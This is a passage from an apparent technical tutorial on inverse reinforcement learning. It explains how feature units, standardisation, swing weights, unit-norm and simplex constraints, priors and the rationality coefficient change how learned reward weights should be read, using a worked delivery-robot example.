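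King then adds a third input, how beneficial the person believes doctors to be on a scale from 1 to 10, with a coefficient of 2. Beliefs and apples have no common unit, and in King's view standardising doesn't create one, so it provides no basis for comparing their coefficients. The result is also awkward to put into words: eating one more standard deviation of apples lowers the number of visits by 0.9 standard deviations.

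His most serious objection is that a standardised coefficient mixes the strength of a relationship with the spread of the input in the sample. He shows this with three data points, where the input is 2, 4 and 4 and the outcome is 5, 5 and 6. The slope is 0.25 and the standardised coefficient is 0.50. Adding a fourth point exactly on the existing line, with an input of 20 and an outcome of 9.5, leaves the slope at 0.25. But the standard deviation of the input rises from 1.16 to 8.39, and the standardised coefficient rises to 0.98.

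The same fourth point would change a standardised reward weight more. In King's example, it also raises the standard deviation of the outcome, which offsets much of the change. A reward weight learned from choices has no measured outcome to provide this offset, so the fourth point would make the standardised weight about seven times as large.

In the title of an article for epidemiologists, Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) call it a fallacy to use standardised coefficients as measures of effect. The University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* says the method's main weakness is that it confuses relationships with sample variances, and notes that some fairly recent textbooks still present standardised coefficients favourably.

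Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, defends standardising as a default, though he accepts that it doesn't solve the problems of causal interpretation or of comparison between datasets. He argues that the usual alternative, reporting coefficients in whatever units the data file uses, is worse. In a regression of the logarithm of men's earnings on height, the coefficient is 0.024 per inch, 0.00096 per millimetre or 1,549 per mile, and a reader has to think about the unit to interpret any of these numbers.

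He divides by two standard deviations rather than one to make the other inputs comparable with yes-or-no inputs. If half of the people in a sample are women, the standard deviation of the input "female" is 0.5, so the step from 0 to 1 is two standard deviations. When the other inputs are divided by two standard deviations, each coefficient describes roughly a change from a low value to a high one.

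Gelman's main example predicts which party Americans identify with, on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. In the original units, the coefficient for being black is −0.98 and the one for the parents' party is 0.49 per point, half as large. Dividing the parents' party by two standard deviations, or 3.4 points, raises its coefficient to 1.66, well above the one for race in magnitude. Rescaling therefore reverses the ranking of the two coefficients without changing how well the model predicts.

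Gelman acknowledges in a footnote that rare events are a harder case. He normally leaves yes-or-no inputs as they are, but suggests dividing them by two standard deviations as an option. The choice matters for two of the robot's features from the previous section, blocking a doorway, which happens in 1 delivery in 100, and using the lift, which happens in every second delivery.

| | Blocking a doorway | Using the lift |
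|---|---|---|
| Weight | −3 | −0.2 |
| Weight × two standard deviations | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Average contribution per delivery | −0.03 | −0.1 |

By the first measure, blocking a doorway matters 15 times as much as using the lift. By the second, which multiplies by two standard deviations, it matters 3 times as much. By the third, using the lift matters over 3 times as much as blocking a doorway. The second measure is the hardest to explain to someone who runs the robot.

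Gelman also mentions Bring's objection that a standard deviation describes how an input varies overall, while a coefficient describes the effect of changing that input with the others held fixed. If long routes are usually crowded too, path length varies less among routes with the same time near people. With a correlation of 0.9 between the two features, a standard deviation of 50 m overall falls to about 22 m among such routes. The standardised weight of −1 is then based on more than twice the variation in path length that is typically available when time near people is fixed.

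King and Gelman disagree less than the tone of their dispute suggests, and mainly about whether standardising should be automatic. King allows it where it seems the more natural measure, such as for some psychological scales, as long as researchers justify it for each variable. Gelman recommends rescaled coefficients alongside the original ones, and is happy to keep well-understood units such as percentage points of unemployment.

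For reward functions, King's position seems stronger when the features are in metres, seconds or dollars, because people can judge trade-offs in those units. Gelman's seems stronger for features such as a learned "risk score", where a unit has no obvious meaning and the spread in a stated dataset is at least a starting point. In both cases readers need the original weights along with the ranges or standard deviations, which can be provided with one extra column in a table.

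### Swing weights

Gelman lists another way to scale an input: choose a low and a high value and report the effect of going from one to the other, for example from age 30 to age 60. The analyst then chooses the range instead of taking it from the data. Multi-criteria decision analysis is a set of methods for choosing between options that differ on several criteria. Analysts using it ask people questions based on the same idea, and the resulting numbers are called swing weights.

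For the robot in the warehouse, an analyst could ask the manager for swing weights like this:

1. Describe the worst possible route, which is 250 m long with 4 s near people.
2. Ask which single improvement the manager would make first: shortening the path to 50 m, or cutting the time near people to zero. The chosen swing gets 100 points.
3. Ask how valuable the other swing is on the same scale.
4. Divide the points by their total, so that they sum to one.

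A manager who shares the robot's preferences would give 100 points to the swing in path length, worth 4 units of reward, and 50 to the swing in time near people, worth 2. The weights are therefore 0.67 and 0.33. In the clinic, the swing in time near people is worth 5 and the swing in path length is worth 1, so the manager would give them 100 and 20 points. Dividing each feature's points by its range gives the same trade-off in both buildings, 25 m of path per second near people.

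These are the same proportions as in the range-normalised weights, but the manager knows the ranges when answering, whereas a driver on Highway 101 never saw the maxima that the researchers later divided by. People asked a question like "how important is path length to you?" aren't given a range either, so each has to imagine one, and two people with the same preferences may give different answers.

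Swing weights only work if people take the range into account. When a range shrinks to a quarter, the value of the swing should too. Decision analysts have found that people often adjust their answers too little. They call this range insensitivity. People may be expressing a general sense that path length is important, whatever the range is.

The resulting errors can be large. Suppose the manager also gives 100 points to path length and 50 to time near people in the clinic, without adjusting for the new ranges. The weights are then 100/50 = 2 points per metre and 50/10 = 5 points per second, so one second near a person offsets only 2.5 m of path instead of 25 m. If the manager adjusts partway and gives both swings 100 points, one second offsets 5 m.

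Weights learned from choices don't have this problem, because the software multiplies by the range. But a designer who sets weights for normalised features by hand is in the manager's position. If they keep the same weights when the robot moves from the warehouse to the clinic and the software recomputes the ranges, the robot will accept ten times as much time near people to save a metre. The designer can catch this by converting the weights back into metres per second after each change of range and checking whether the trade-off is still the one they want.

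## Unit-norm, simplex and fixed-weight constraints

Changing a feature's unit or range changes its weight relative to the others. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number preserves their ratios and scales every difference in reward by that number. For example, doubling the weights from −0.02 and −0.5 to −0.04 and −1 increases route B's advantage over route A from 0.2 to 0.4, but a robot that always takes the best route behaves as before. We therefore cannot infer the length of the weight vector from the behaviour of a perfectly consistent chooser.

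A constraint can pick one length and also rule out the all-zero reward, which fits any behaviour. Self, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Online Observer-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, need one for both reasons, because any positive multiple of the true weights satisfies their equations for an optimal controller, and so do weights of zero. These are the usual choices:

- Unit norm, ‖w‖₂ = 1: the squares of the weights add up to one.
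- Norm cap, ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1: the squares add up to at most one. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm uses this.
- Simplex: no weight is negative, and the weights add up to one. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, use this.
- Fixed weight: the researcher sets one weight to a known value, such as 1, and estimates the others. Self and colleagues use this.

In Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the cap on the weight vector's length works like a unit-norm constraint whenever the expert beats all the earlier policies, because a longer vector then gives a wider margin. In the noisy-choice model, a cap is also an assumption about how noisy the chooser is.

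Constraining the length of the weight vector doesn't remove every ambiguity. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, give the example of a person who always eats a muffin when cake and vegetable soup are also available. One candidate reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup −1. Another swaps the values of the cake and the soup. Under both, the muffin is worth 0.01 less than the best option, so the two rewards fit the behaviour equally well. They also have the same length, so normalising can't distinguish them.

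### Reading a constrained weight

The table shows the magnitudes of the robot's weights, with path length first and time near people second. Before using the simplex constraint, the designer has to reverse both features so that higher values are better.

| | Path length in metres | Path length in kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.02, 0.5 | 20, 0.5 |
| Unit norm | 0.04, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.02 |
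| Simplex | 0.04, 0.96 | 0.98, 0.02 |
| Path-length weight fixed at 1 | 1, 25 | 1, 0.025 |

All of these weights describe the same preferences, but a reader who sees only "0.98 and 0.02" might well conclude that the robot hardly minds being near people.

Rounding the weights to two decimals can also distort the trade-off between them. In metres, the unit-norm weights give a trade-off of 1.00/0.04 = 25 m per second near a person. In kilometres, they give 0.02/1.00 = 0.02 km, or 20 m, because 0.025 has been rounded to 0.02. Constraints often make some weights very small, so printing a fixed number of significant digits is better than printing a fixed number of decimals.

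The meaning of a weight such as 0.6 depends on the constraint and the number of features. With a unit norm and two features, the other weight must have a larger magnitude, 0.8, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. With ten features, the other nine weights might each be about 0.27, and 0.6 would be by far the largest.

On the simplex, a weight of 0.6 is 60% of the sum of the weights. If every feature goes up by one unit at the same time, that feature contributes 60% of the change in reward. The weights have different units, such as reward per metre and reward per second, so this share changes with the choice of units and doesn't measure the feature's importance.

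Under the fixed-weight constraint, a weight of 0.6 means that one unit of the feature offsets 0.6 units of the reference feature. This is the easiest of these numbers to interpret because it is a trade-off ratio.

The reference weight must not be zero, however, and its sign must be known. *Online inverse reinforcement learning with limited data* (Self, Mahmud and colleagues, 2020) meets both conditions by fixing a weight on control effort, which its model assumes to be positive. If a chooser hardly cares about the reference feature, the other weights become very large and unstable. For example, changing the path-length weight from −0.0001 to −0.0002 per metre would change the rescaled weight on time near people from 5,000 to 2,500.

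Constraints also affect how far apart two reward functions seem to be. Arora and Doshi advise against judging a learned reward by its distance from the true one, because rewards that differ in scale or by a constant can produce the same optimal behaviour. Giving both weight vectors unit length removes differences in scale, but the angle between them still depends on the units. The robot's weights and the rival pair of −0.02 per metre and −0.1 per second are 9.0° apart in metres and 1.1° apart in kilometres. In either unit, a second near a person is equivalent to 25 m under the robot's weights and 5 m under the rival pair.

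### More features, smaller weights

Under a unit norm or on the simplex, adding a feature shrinks the other weights even if the preferences haven't changed. Suppose the designer adds "blocking a doorway", with a weight of −3. The unit-norm weight on time near people falls from 1.00 to 0.16 in magnitude, and the simplex weight falls from 0.96 to 0.14. One second near a person still counts as much as 25 m of path length. With the path-length weight fixed at 1, time near people keeps its weight of 25 and the new feature gets 150.

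Splitting a feature can have a similar effect. If the designer splits time near people into separate features for adults and children, both with a weight of −0.5, each gets a unit-norm weight of 0.71 and a simplex weight of 0.49. More generally, k equally large weights are each 1/√k under a unit norm and 1/k on the simplex, or 0.2 and 0.04 with 25 features.

A sailing simulation by Neu and Szepesvári is an extreme case. Five of its six features describe the boat's direction relative to the wind, and the sixth is delay. The true weights are −1, −2, −3, −4, −100,000 and −3. The weight of −100,000 is on sailing into the wind and in effect forbids it. When the weights are scaled to unit length, this one becomes −1.00000 and the others fall between −0.00001 and −0.00004. Rounding to two decimals would turn the others into zeros, although they determine every choice among the permitted directions.

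The same effect may explain some puzzling weights in Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment. They print the weights of 6 of their 15 features. For the driver who stays in the middle lane, the squares of these six weights add up to 0.997, so the vector has a length of almost 1. In another driving style, avoiding collisions is the highest priority, but the collision weight is only −0.077, and the squares of the six printed weights add up to less than 0.01. If this vector also has length 1, nearly all of its length comes from the other nine features, which describe the distance to the nearest car in the lane.

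Abbeel and Ng also describe a simpler version of their algorithm that doesn't fix the length of the weights, and it may have produced these numbers instead. It uses the remaining gap between the expert's feature totals and the learner's as the weight vector, so the weights shrink as the learner gets closer to the expert. In that case, −0.077 partly reflects how well the learner was already driving. Either way, we can't conclude that this driver cares less about crashing than the other driver cares about the middle lane, where the weight was 0.81.

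Some caps on the weights grow with the number of features. Lazzati and colleagues assume that the feature vector has length at most 1 and the weight vector has length at most √d, where d is the number of features. A weight of 1 on every feature therefore exactly meets the cap for any d. The two limits have to be considered together, because a designer who shrinks the features to meet the first has to enlarge the weights to keep the same reward, and may then exceed the second.

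### Feature directions on the simplex

Like Shi and Knox's default setup, the simplex assumes that more of every feature is better or at least no worse. Syed and Schapire use this assumption to do better than the expert. They treat learning as a game in which an opponent picks the weights and the learner picks the policy:

1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Find the best policy for the current weights.
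3. Reduce each feature's weight by more the better this policy does on that feature compared with the expert, and rescale the weights to add up to one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then return a random mixture of all the policies found.

The weights therefore move towards the features on which the learner does worst relative to the expert. They describe an unfavourable case for the learner to prepare for, so they are a poor guide to what the expert cares about.

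Knowing in advance whether more of each feature is good or bad can help a lot. In a driving simulation, Syed and Schapire's "bad" expert drove slowly, hit other cars 2.23 times per second and went off the road 8 times per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced both rates exactly. The simplex method's features already encoded that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad, and its policy drove at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road.

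If the designer gets a feature's direction wrong, the simplex constraint can hide the mistake. Suppose someone flips the sign of time near people but not of path length. The correct weight on path length is now negative, which the simplex doesn't allow, so a learner fitting the robot's choices will probably set it to zero. A reader would then wrongly conclude that path length doesn't affect the robot's choices.

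When the direction of a feature's effect is uncertain, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. They also add a feature that is always zero to absorb any leftover weight. The simplex can then represent every reward that Abbeel and Ng's assumptions allow, but the method goes back to imitating the expert. The individual weights also lose their meaning. For a single feature, a weight of 0.5 on the original, 0.1 on its negative and 0.4 on the zero feature gives the same reward as weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

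Even a constant offset in a feature can matter when an opponent picks the weights. Syed and Schapire also run their method without an expert, to look for the policy with the best reward under the worst possible weights. These put all the weight on the feature with the lowest average. In the driving simulation, the collision feature is 0 during contact with another car and 1/2 otherwise, the off-road feature works the same way, and the speed feature is 1/2, 3/4 or 1. Speed can't lower the worst case, because it never falls below 1/2 and the other two features never exceed 1/2. The resulting policy avoids all collisions.

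Suppose a designer subtracts 1/2 from the speed feature, so its values become 0, 1/4 and 1/2. For any fixed weights, this lowers the reward of every step by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. But driving at medium speed without collisions now has a worst case of 1/4, while driving fast and touching other cars 10% of the time has a worst case of 0.45, so the rule ranks the second policy higher.

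### Rescaling after the fit and constraining during it

A researcher can finish learning the weights and then divide them all by the length of the weight vector or by the sum of the weights. This preserves the ratios between weights, so one second near a person still offsets 25 m whether the original fit used metres or kilometres.

Constraining the weights during the fit can change their ratios. The constraint makes no difference if the method only checks which weights are consistent with the choices, because multiplying weights by a positive number doesn't affect their consistency. But many methods also rank some consistent weights above others, and the ranking often depends on the feature units.

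The first round of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is an example of this. Suppose the expert's route is 100 m long with 1 s near people, and the starting policy's route is 140 m long with 3 s near people. The weights with the widest margin are proportional to the expert's features minus the starting policy's.

| | Metres | Kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| Feature difference | −40, −2 | −0.04, −2 |
| Weights with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 | −0.999, −0.050 | −0.020, −1.000 |
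| Distance that offsets 1 s near a person | 0.05 m | 50 km |

A correct conversion to kilometres would divide the ratio of the time weight to the path-length weight by 1,000, but the margin rule multiplies it by 1,000, so the two trade-offs differ by a factor of a million. Later rounds add more policies that the expert has to beat, which may bring the trade-offs closer together.

Penalties on large weights, such as the squared (L2) penalty in the highway study, have a similar problem. An L1 penalty uses the weights' magnitudes instead of their squares. If it is 0.01 times the sum of the magnitudes, the weight on path length adds 0.0002 to the penalty when length is in metres and 0.2 when it is in kilometres. If including path length improves the fit by 0.05, keeping the weight at its full size is worthwhile in metres but not in kilometres. L1 penalties often set such weights to exactly zero.

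*Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2023) applies the simplex constraint during the fit. If the expert's policy is optimal, small changes to it don't improve its expected reward, so the gradient of that reward is zero. The method looks for weights that make the gradient as small as possible. It needs a constraint because halving all the weights would halve the gradient, and setting them to zero would make it zero.

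The correct weights bring the gradient to zero in any unit if the data are perfect. When the data are imperfect, the smallest gradient may be above zero, and a learner under the simplex constraint then tends to put more weight on features with small numerical values. For example, if path length is in kilometres, the learner can get a small gradient by putting nearly all the weight on path length, because its values are small.

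Qu and colleagues also compare different lists of features, and penalise each list by an amount that grows with the largest values its features take. Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s and records its features every second, so each step has at most 1 m of path length and 1 s of time near people. Adding time near people to a list that contains only path length doubles the sum of these limits, from 1 to 2, when path length is in metres, but raises it about a thousandfold, from 0.001 to 1.001, when path length is in kilometres. The unit of path length could therefore affect whether the method includes time near people.

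### Priors over directions

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible set of weights before any choices are observed. If the weights have unit length, a prior that makes all directions equally likely may seem neutral. For a robot with two weights, both known to be negative, this prior spreads probability evenly over a quarter circle of directions.

With path length in metres, one second near a person is worth more than 25 m only if the weight vector's direction is within 2.3° of the time axis, which has a prior probability of 2.3/90, or about 2.5%. With path length in kilometres, the same condition holds unless the direction is within 1.4° of the path-length axis, so its probability is 98.4%. Changing the unit from metres to kilometres therefore makes the learner's prior go from almost ruling out this trade-off to almost assuming it. A prior that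 is uniform over the simplex gives nearly the same result, with 3.8% in metres and 97.6% in kilometres.

Data reduce the disagreement. If a perfectly consistent chooser picks route B over route A, implying that a second is worth at least 20 m, and a later choice implies that it is worth at most 30 m, then a second is worth between 20 and 30 m to that chooser.

| Probability that 1 s is worth more than 25 m | Metres | Kilometres |
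|---|---|---|
| Before any choices | 2.5% | 98.4% |
| After the first choice | 80% | 99.7% |
| After both choices | 40% | 50% |

The unit matters less once the choices have narrowed the trade-off to a small interval. With few choices or many features, the prior can still determine much of the result.

If the learner uses range-normalised features instead, the prior depends on the building. The probability that a second is worth more than 25 m is 70% in the warehouse and 13% in the clinic. A designer who has some idea of the trade-off can put the prior on the trade-off itself. For example, a belief that one second is worth between 5 and 100 m converts exactly to between 0.005 and 0.1 km.

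### The guarantee and feature scales

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also depends on the length of the true weights. Let μ(π) be the average feature totals of the learner's policy and μ_E those of the expert, with later steps discounted. If the two are at most ε apart, the difference in reward satisfies

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ 1 × ε.

The first step holds for any two vectors by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second requires the true weight vector to have a length of at most 1. Abbeel and Ng make the slightly stronger assumption that the magnitudes of the true weights add up to at most 1. Because their features lie between 0 and 1, this keeps the reward at each time step between −1 and 1.

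With distance measured in metres, the robot's weights have length 0.50, which is within the cap. If the learner's feature totals are within 0.1 of the expert's, its reward is within 0.05. With distance in kilometres, the weights have length 20, and the same gap of 0.1 allows a difference in reward of 2, because 0.1 km is 100 m, which lowers the reward by 2 units at 0.02 per metre.

Neu and Szepesvári support their objection about feature scales with a counterexample. It has two features with equal true weights of √2/2, or about 0.71. The expert's total is zero on the first feature and some positive number on the second. The learner matches the expert on the second feature but falls short by ε on the first. They then multiply the features in the true reward by λ₁ and λ₂, while the learner goes on using the old scale. The learner's reward divided by the expert's is

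1 − (λ₁/λ₂) × ε/μ_E,₂,

where μ_E,₂ is the expert's total on the second feature. With ε = 0.01 and μ_E,₂ = 1, the learner gets 99% of the expert's reward if λ₁ and λ₂ are equal. If λ₁ is 1,000 times λ₂, the ratio is −9. It has no lower limit as λ₁/λ₂ grows, even though the learner's features are within ε of the expert's on the old scale.

The printed example mistakenly sets the learner's total on the second feature to zero. The formula requires it to equal the expert's total, and the argument works with that correction. A total of zero would also put the learner more than ε away from the expert, which contradicts the example's assumption.

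This objection doesn't disprove Abbeel and Ng's theorem. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.001, the true weights in the learner's units are about 0.71 and 0.0007, which meet the theorem's conditions. The learner's reward is 0.007 below the expert's, within the promised 0.01. The ratio of the learner's reward to the expert's is still −9, because the expert's reward is only 0.0007. Abbeel and Ng limit the absolute loss, whereas Neu and Szepesvári ask for a good ratio. The objection still matters in practice, because a designer who doesn't know the correct scale can't tell whether an absolute loss of 0.01 is small.

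### Testing the effect of feature scales

Neu and Szepesvári propose a method that adjusts the weights until the resulting policy matches the expert's actions. An ordinary gradient method measures each step by how far the weights move, which depends on the features' units. The natural gradient measures each step by how much the policy changes, so with very small steps it passes through the same policies whatever the units.

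Neu and Szepesvári tested the methods in 10 × 10 grid worlds where a move succeeds 70% of the time. The reward had five randomly constructed features and random weights between −1 and 1. The learners usually saw ten trajectories of 100 steps from an optimal policy. The error was the squared difference between the action probabilities of the learned policy and the expert's, with more weight on cells the expert visits often. For Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method, they used the best policy from the first 100 rounds, which slightly favours that method.

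The table gives the mean error, with the deviation between runs in brackets. RPROP is a gradient method that adapts its step sizes.

| | Original features | Transformed features |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | 0.005 (0.001) | 0 (0) |
| RPROP | 0.013 (0.013) | 0.011 (0.008) |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.001 (0.007) | 0.026 (0.024) |
| Max-margin | 0.047 (0.148) | 0.070 (0.023) |

Neu and Szepesvári conclude that the max-margin method performs much worse after the transformation. But they transformed the features with a matrix of random numbers between 0 and 1, which mixed the features as well as rescaling them. For the robot, a mixed feature might be 0.3 times path length plus 0.8 times time near people. Mixed features tend to resemble each other, which can make learning harder for reasons unrelated to units. A test of units alone would multiply each feature by its own positive number.

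The max-margin results also vary too much to support a strong conclusion. The mean error rises by 0.023, but the deviation with the original features is 0.148. Even if that mean came from 25 runs, its standard error would be about 0.03, which is larger than the rise.

The two gradient methods make a better comparison because they minimise the same error and differ only in how they choose their steps. The transformation raised the ordinary gradient's error from 0.001 to 0.026 but didn't harm the natural gradient. Neu and Szepesvári's plots show that the ordinary gradient still reaches good solutions eventually, so the transformation mainly slowed its learning. If a researcher stops such a method early, the weights they report may still depend on the scale of the features.

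## Why behaviour fixes only the product of the weights and the rationality coefficient

Doubling all the weights doesn't change what a perfectly consistent chooser does, but it makes a noisy chooser pick the better option more often. Doubling the rationality coefficient β has exactly the same effect, so we can't use noisy choices to determine the length of the weight vector separately from β.

### Comparisons

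Suppose the delivery robot's manager answers N questions about pairs of routes, and let ψₙ be the features of the chosen route minus those of the rejected one. Under the noisy-choice model, the probability of all the answers together (the likelihood) is

L(β, w) = ∏ₙ 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·ψₙ)).

The formula contains β and w only as the product βw. If we divide β by any positive number k and multiply the weights by k, then (β/k)(kw)·ψₙ = β w·ψₙ, so the probability of each answer stays the same. More answers can't separate β from w, because the equality holds for every answer.

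| β | Weight on path length | Weight on time near people | Gap between A and B | Probability of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.02 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 88% |
| 1 | −0.2 | −5 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | −2 | −50 | 20 | 88% |

One second near a person offsets 25 m in every row. The top row describes a careful manager with little at stake and the bottom row describes a careless manager with a lot at stake, but their answers are statistically identical.

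The manager's answers can still determine the product βw. If the manager picks B over A 88% of the time, the log-odds are 2, so 40βw₁ − 2βw₂ = 2. Suppose two other routes differ only in length, by 10 m, and the manager picks the longer one 12% of the time. Then 10βw₁ = −2, which gives βw₁ = −0.2 and βw₂ = −5. The first pair of routes alone would not determine βw, because βw = (0, −1), which gives path length no weight, would fit just as well.

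In general, the feature differences have to vary in as many independent directions as there are features for behaviour to determine the product. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) proves that the choice probabilities then determine the product uniquely, and that a simplex constraint splits the product into one set of weights and one temperature. The same problem arises in the probit model as in the logit model, because larger weights can always compensate for a larger spread of the noise.

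### Sequential tasks

In a sequential task, the person chooses an action at every step and has to take later steps into account. A common model assumes that the person's policy π maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( w·φ(sₜ, aₜ) + τ H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ],

where γ is the discount factor, H is the entropy of the choice at each step (how random it is) and τ is the temperature, 1/β. Multiplying both w and τ by k multiplies the whole expression by k. The policy that maximised it before therefore still does.

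Working backwards from the last step also shows that scaling w and τ by the same factor k leaves behaviour unchanged. For a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of an action as exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ). Here Q is the reward of the action plus the expected value of what follows, and V(s) = τ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/τ). At the last step Q is just the reward, so scaling w and τ by k scales Q and V by k too. At each earlier step, Q is a reward plus an expected V, both k times as large, so Q and V again scale by k. The ratio (Q − V)/τ therefore stays the same, and so does the probability of each action.

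For example, suppose that turning left at the first junction commits the robot to route A, which has a total reward of −3.5. Turning right leads to another junction, where the robot can take route B, with a reward of −3.3, or the slightly longer route D, with a reward of −3.7. At τ = 1, the value of turning right is log(e^−3.3 + e^−3.7) = −2.79. This is higher than the reward of either route because the entropy term adds a bonus for having a choice. The robot turns right 67% of the time. If all rewards and the temperature are ten times as large, the value of turning right is −27.9, the bonus is also ten times as large, and the robot still turns right 67% of the time. If only the rewards are ten times as large, it turns right 88% of the time.

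Some researchers instead apply the choice formula to the ordinary optimal values, without an entropy bonus. The result is the same because those values scale with the reward. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that the data don't identify the scale of the reward and the temperature separately. They therefore set τ = 1 and interpret rewards in the resulting units, which they describe as standard practice.

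This ambiguity comes from multiplying the reward, whereas constant shifts and potential shaping add to it. Shaping adds Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] to each step's reward, where Φ is any function of the state and s′ is the next state. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that this leaves a noisy chooser's policy unchanged, and restates an older result from economics that no other change to the reward does so when the temperature is fixed. Without discounting, the added terms cancel along a route except at its two ends, so all routes between the same two places gain the same amount. If one of the robot's features were "metres of progress towards the destination", its weight could therefore take any value. Economists who study dynamic discrete choice (sequences of decisions such as when to replace a bus engine) remove the additive ambiguity by setting the reward of one action in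 each state to a known value, often zero. Setting it to zero doesn't determine the scale, because zero times k is still zero. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that knowing β doesn't remove the ambiguity from potential shaping.

### Leaving β out

Many papers omit β from the choice formula. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that this amounts to assuming β = 1. Knox and colleagues leave the temperature out because scaling the reward has the same effect, as long as the choices aren't deterministic. Without β, the model can fit the answers equally well, but the weights it returns are βw rather than w.

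When β = 1, a unit of reward is a unit of log-odds. With a weight of −0.2 on path length, each extra metre therefore multiplies the odds of choosing a route by e^−0.2, or about 0.82.

The length of the weight vector now measures how consistently the person chooses. Suppose the manager answers carefully in the morning, and the fitted weights are −0.2 and −5. By the end of a long shift, β has fallen to a tenth of its morning value, so the fitted weights are −0.02 and −0.5. The manager would still accept 25 m of extra path to avoid one second near a person, but someone who compared the two fits might conclude that the manager had stopped caring about both features.

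How consistent a person's choices look depends on which features the researcher lists. In dynamic discrete choice, the randomness usually represents reasons that the person knows and the researcher doesn't, rather than mistakes. Kang proves that this model and the entropy model give the same choice probabilities under matching normalisations, so we can't tell from behaviour which interpretation is right. If the manager avoids a corridor because it passes a noisy workshop, and no feature records noise, some answers will look erratic. The fitted weights will then tend to be smaller even if the manager never makes a mistake, so "rationality coefficient" is a somewhat misleading name for a number that also falls when a feature is missing.

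Setting β to 1 is harmless only if nothing else in the procedure depends on the size of the weights. Knox and colleagues mention the case of a loss function with additional terms. For example, a squared penalty λ‖w‖² equals (λ/β²)‖v‖², where v = βw, so using β = 10 instead of β = 1 weakens the penalty on v by a factor of 100. The two settings can then give different fits to the same answers.

The scale can also matter after the reward has been learned. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a system such as a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements, and usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) notes that only the ratio of the reward's scale to the size of this penalty matters. Making the reward ten times as large while keeping the same penalty therefore pushes the trained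 model further from the original. The paper calls claims about the right temperature "vacuous" unless the reward scale is fixed.

### Choices without contradictions

If no answer contradicts the others, even the product βw has no best estimate. Suppose the manager answers just two questions. The first answer is route B over route A. In the second, the manager accepts one more second near a person to save 30 m. Both answers fit a trade-off of 25 m per second. With β = 1, the probability of the two answers is as follows:

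| Weight on path length | Weight on time near people | Probability of both answers |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | −0.5 | 29% |
| −0.2 | −5 | 64% |
| −2 | −50 | 99.995% |

Longer weight vectors always fit better, but no finite vector brings the probability to exactly 1. Statisticians call such data separable. *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* (2018) gives the general result that the logistic loss on separable data can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it.

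Contradictory answers make the weights finite. If the manager answers each question ten times and reverses one of the ten answers, the maximum-likelihood weights are −0.33 and −7.7. With 100 answers to each question and one reversal, the weights are −0.69 and −16.1. The trade-off is 23.3 m per second in both cases, and only the rate of reversals has changed.

The weights can grow without limit even when some answers conflict. This happens if the manager reverses an answer only to the question about A and B, and the trade-off then approaches 20 m per second. A theorem by Albert and Anderson covers this case too. As *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) explains, a finite estimate exists only if every set of weights other than all zeros gets at least one answer wrong.

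Software always prints finite weights, so with separable data their size has to come from somewhere else. There are several common sources:

- **A penalty.** With a squared penalty, the size of the weights depends on the penalty's multiplier. If we hold the trade-off at 25 m for simplicity, the highway study's multiplier of 0.01 gives a weight on time near people of −5.0 for the two answers above. A multiplier of 0.001 gives −11.4, and 0.0001 gives −19.7.
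- **A cap.** If the length of the weights can be at most M, the best fit has length M. *Finite sample rates for logistic regression with small noise or few samples* (2023) recommends a large cap as the least intrusive fix, because it has no effect when the data already give a smaller finite estimate. A squared penalty pulls the weights towards zero in either case.
- **A stopping rule.** Gradient methods take smaller and smaller steps as the fit improves. Once the fit is nearly perfect, each tenfold increase in the number of steps adds roughly the same amount to the length of the weights. A researcher who stops after 1,000 steps will report shorter weights than one who stops after 100,000. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) analyses stopping early alongside squared penalties for separable data.

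A Bayesian prior has the same effect as a penalty. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) lists priors among the standard remedies, and recommends using predicted probabilities rather than diverging coefficients to decide when to stop collecting data.

Separable data don't even show that the person is consistent, because with many features and few questions, some set of weights will fit almost any answers. If someone answers 30 questions about routes with 20 features by flipping a coin, there is a 97% chance that some weights fit all 30 answers, provided the feature differences have no special arrangement. An unpenalised fit would then give enormous weights, as it would for a perfectly rational person.

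### Ways to fix the scale

Even when the answers determine the product, the researcher needs an assumption to separate β from the weights. The table uses βw = (−0.2, −5), with path length in metres, and also shows the result in kilometres.

| Assumption | Estimate in metres | Estimate in kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | weights −0.2, −5 | weights −200, −5 |
| Unit norm | β = 5.0 | β = 200 |
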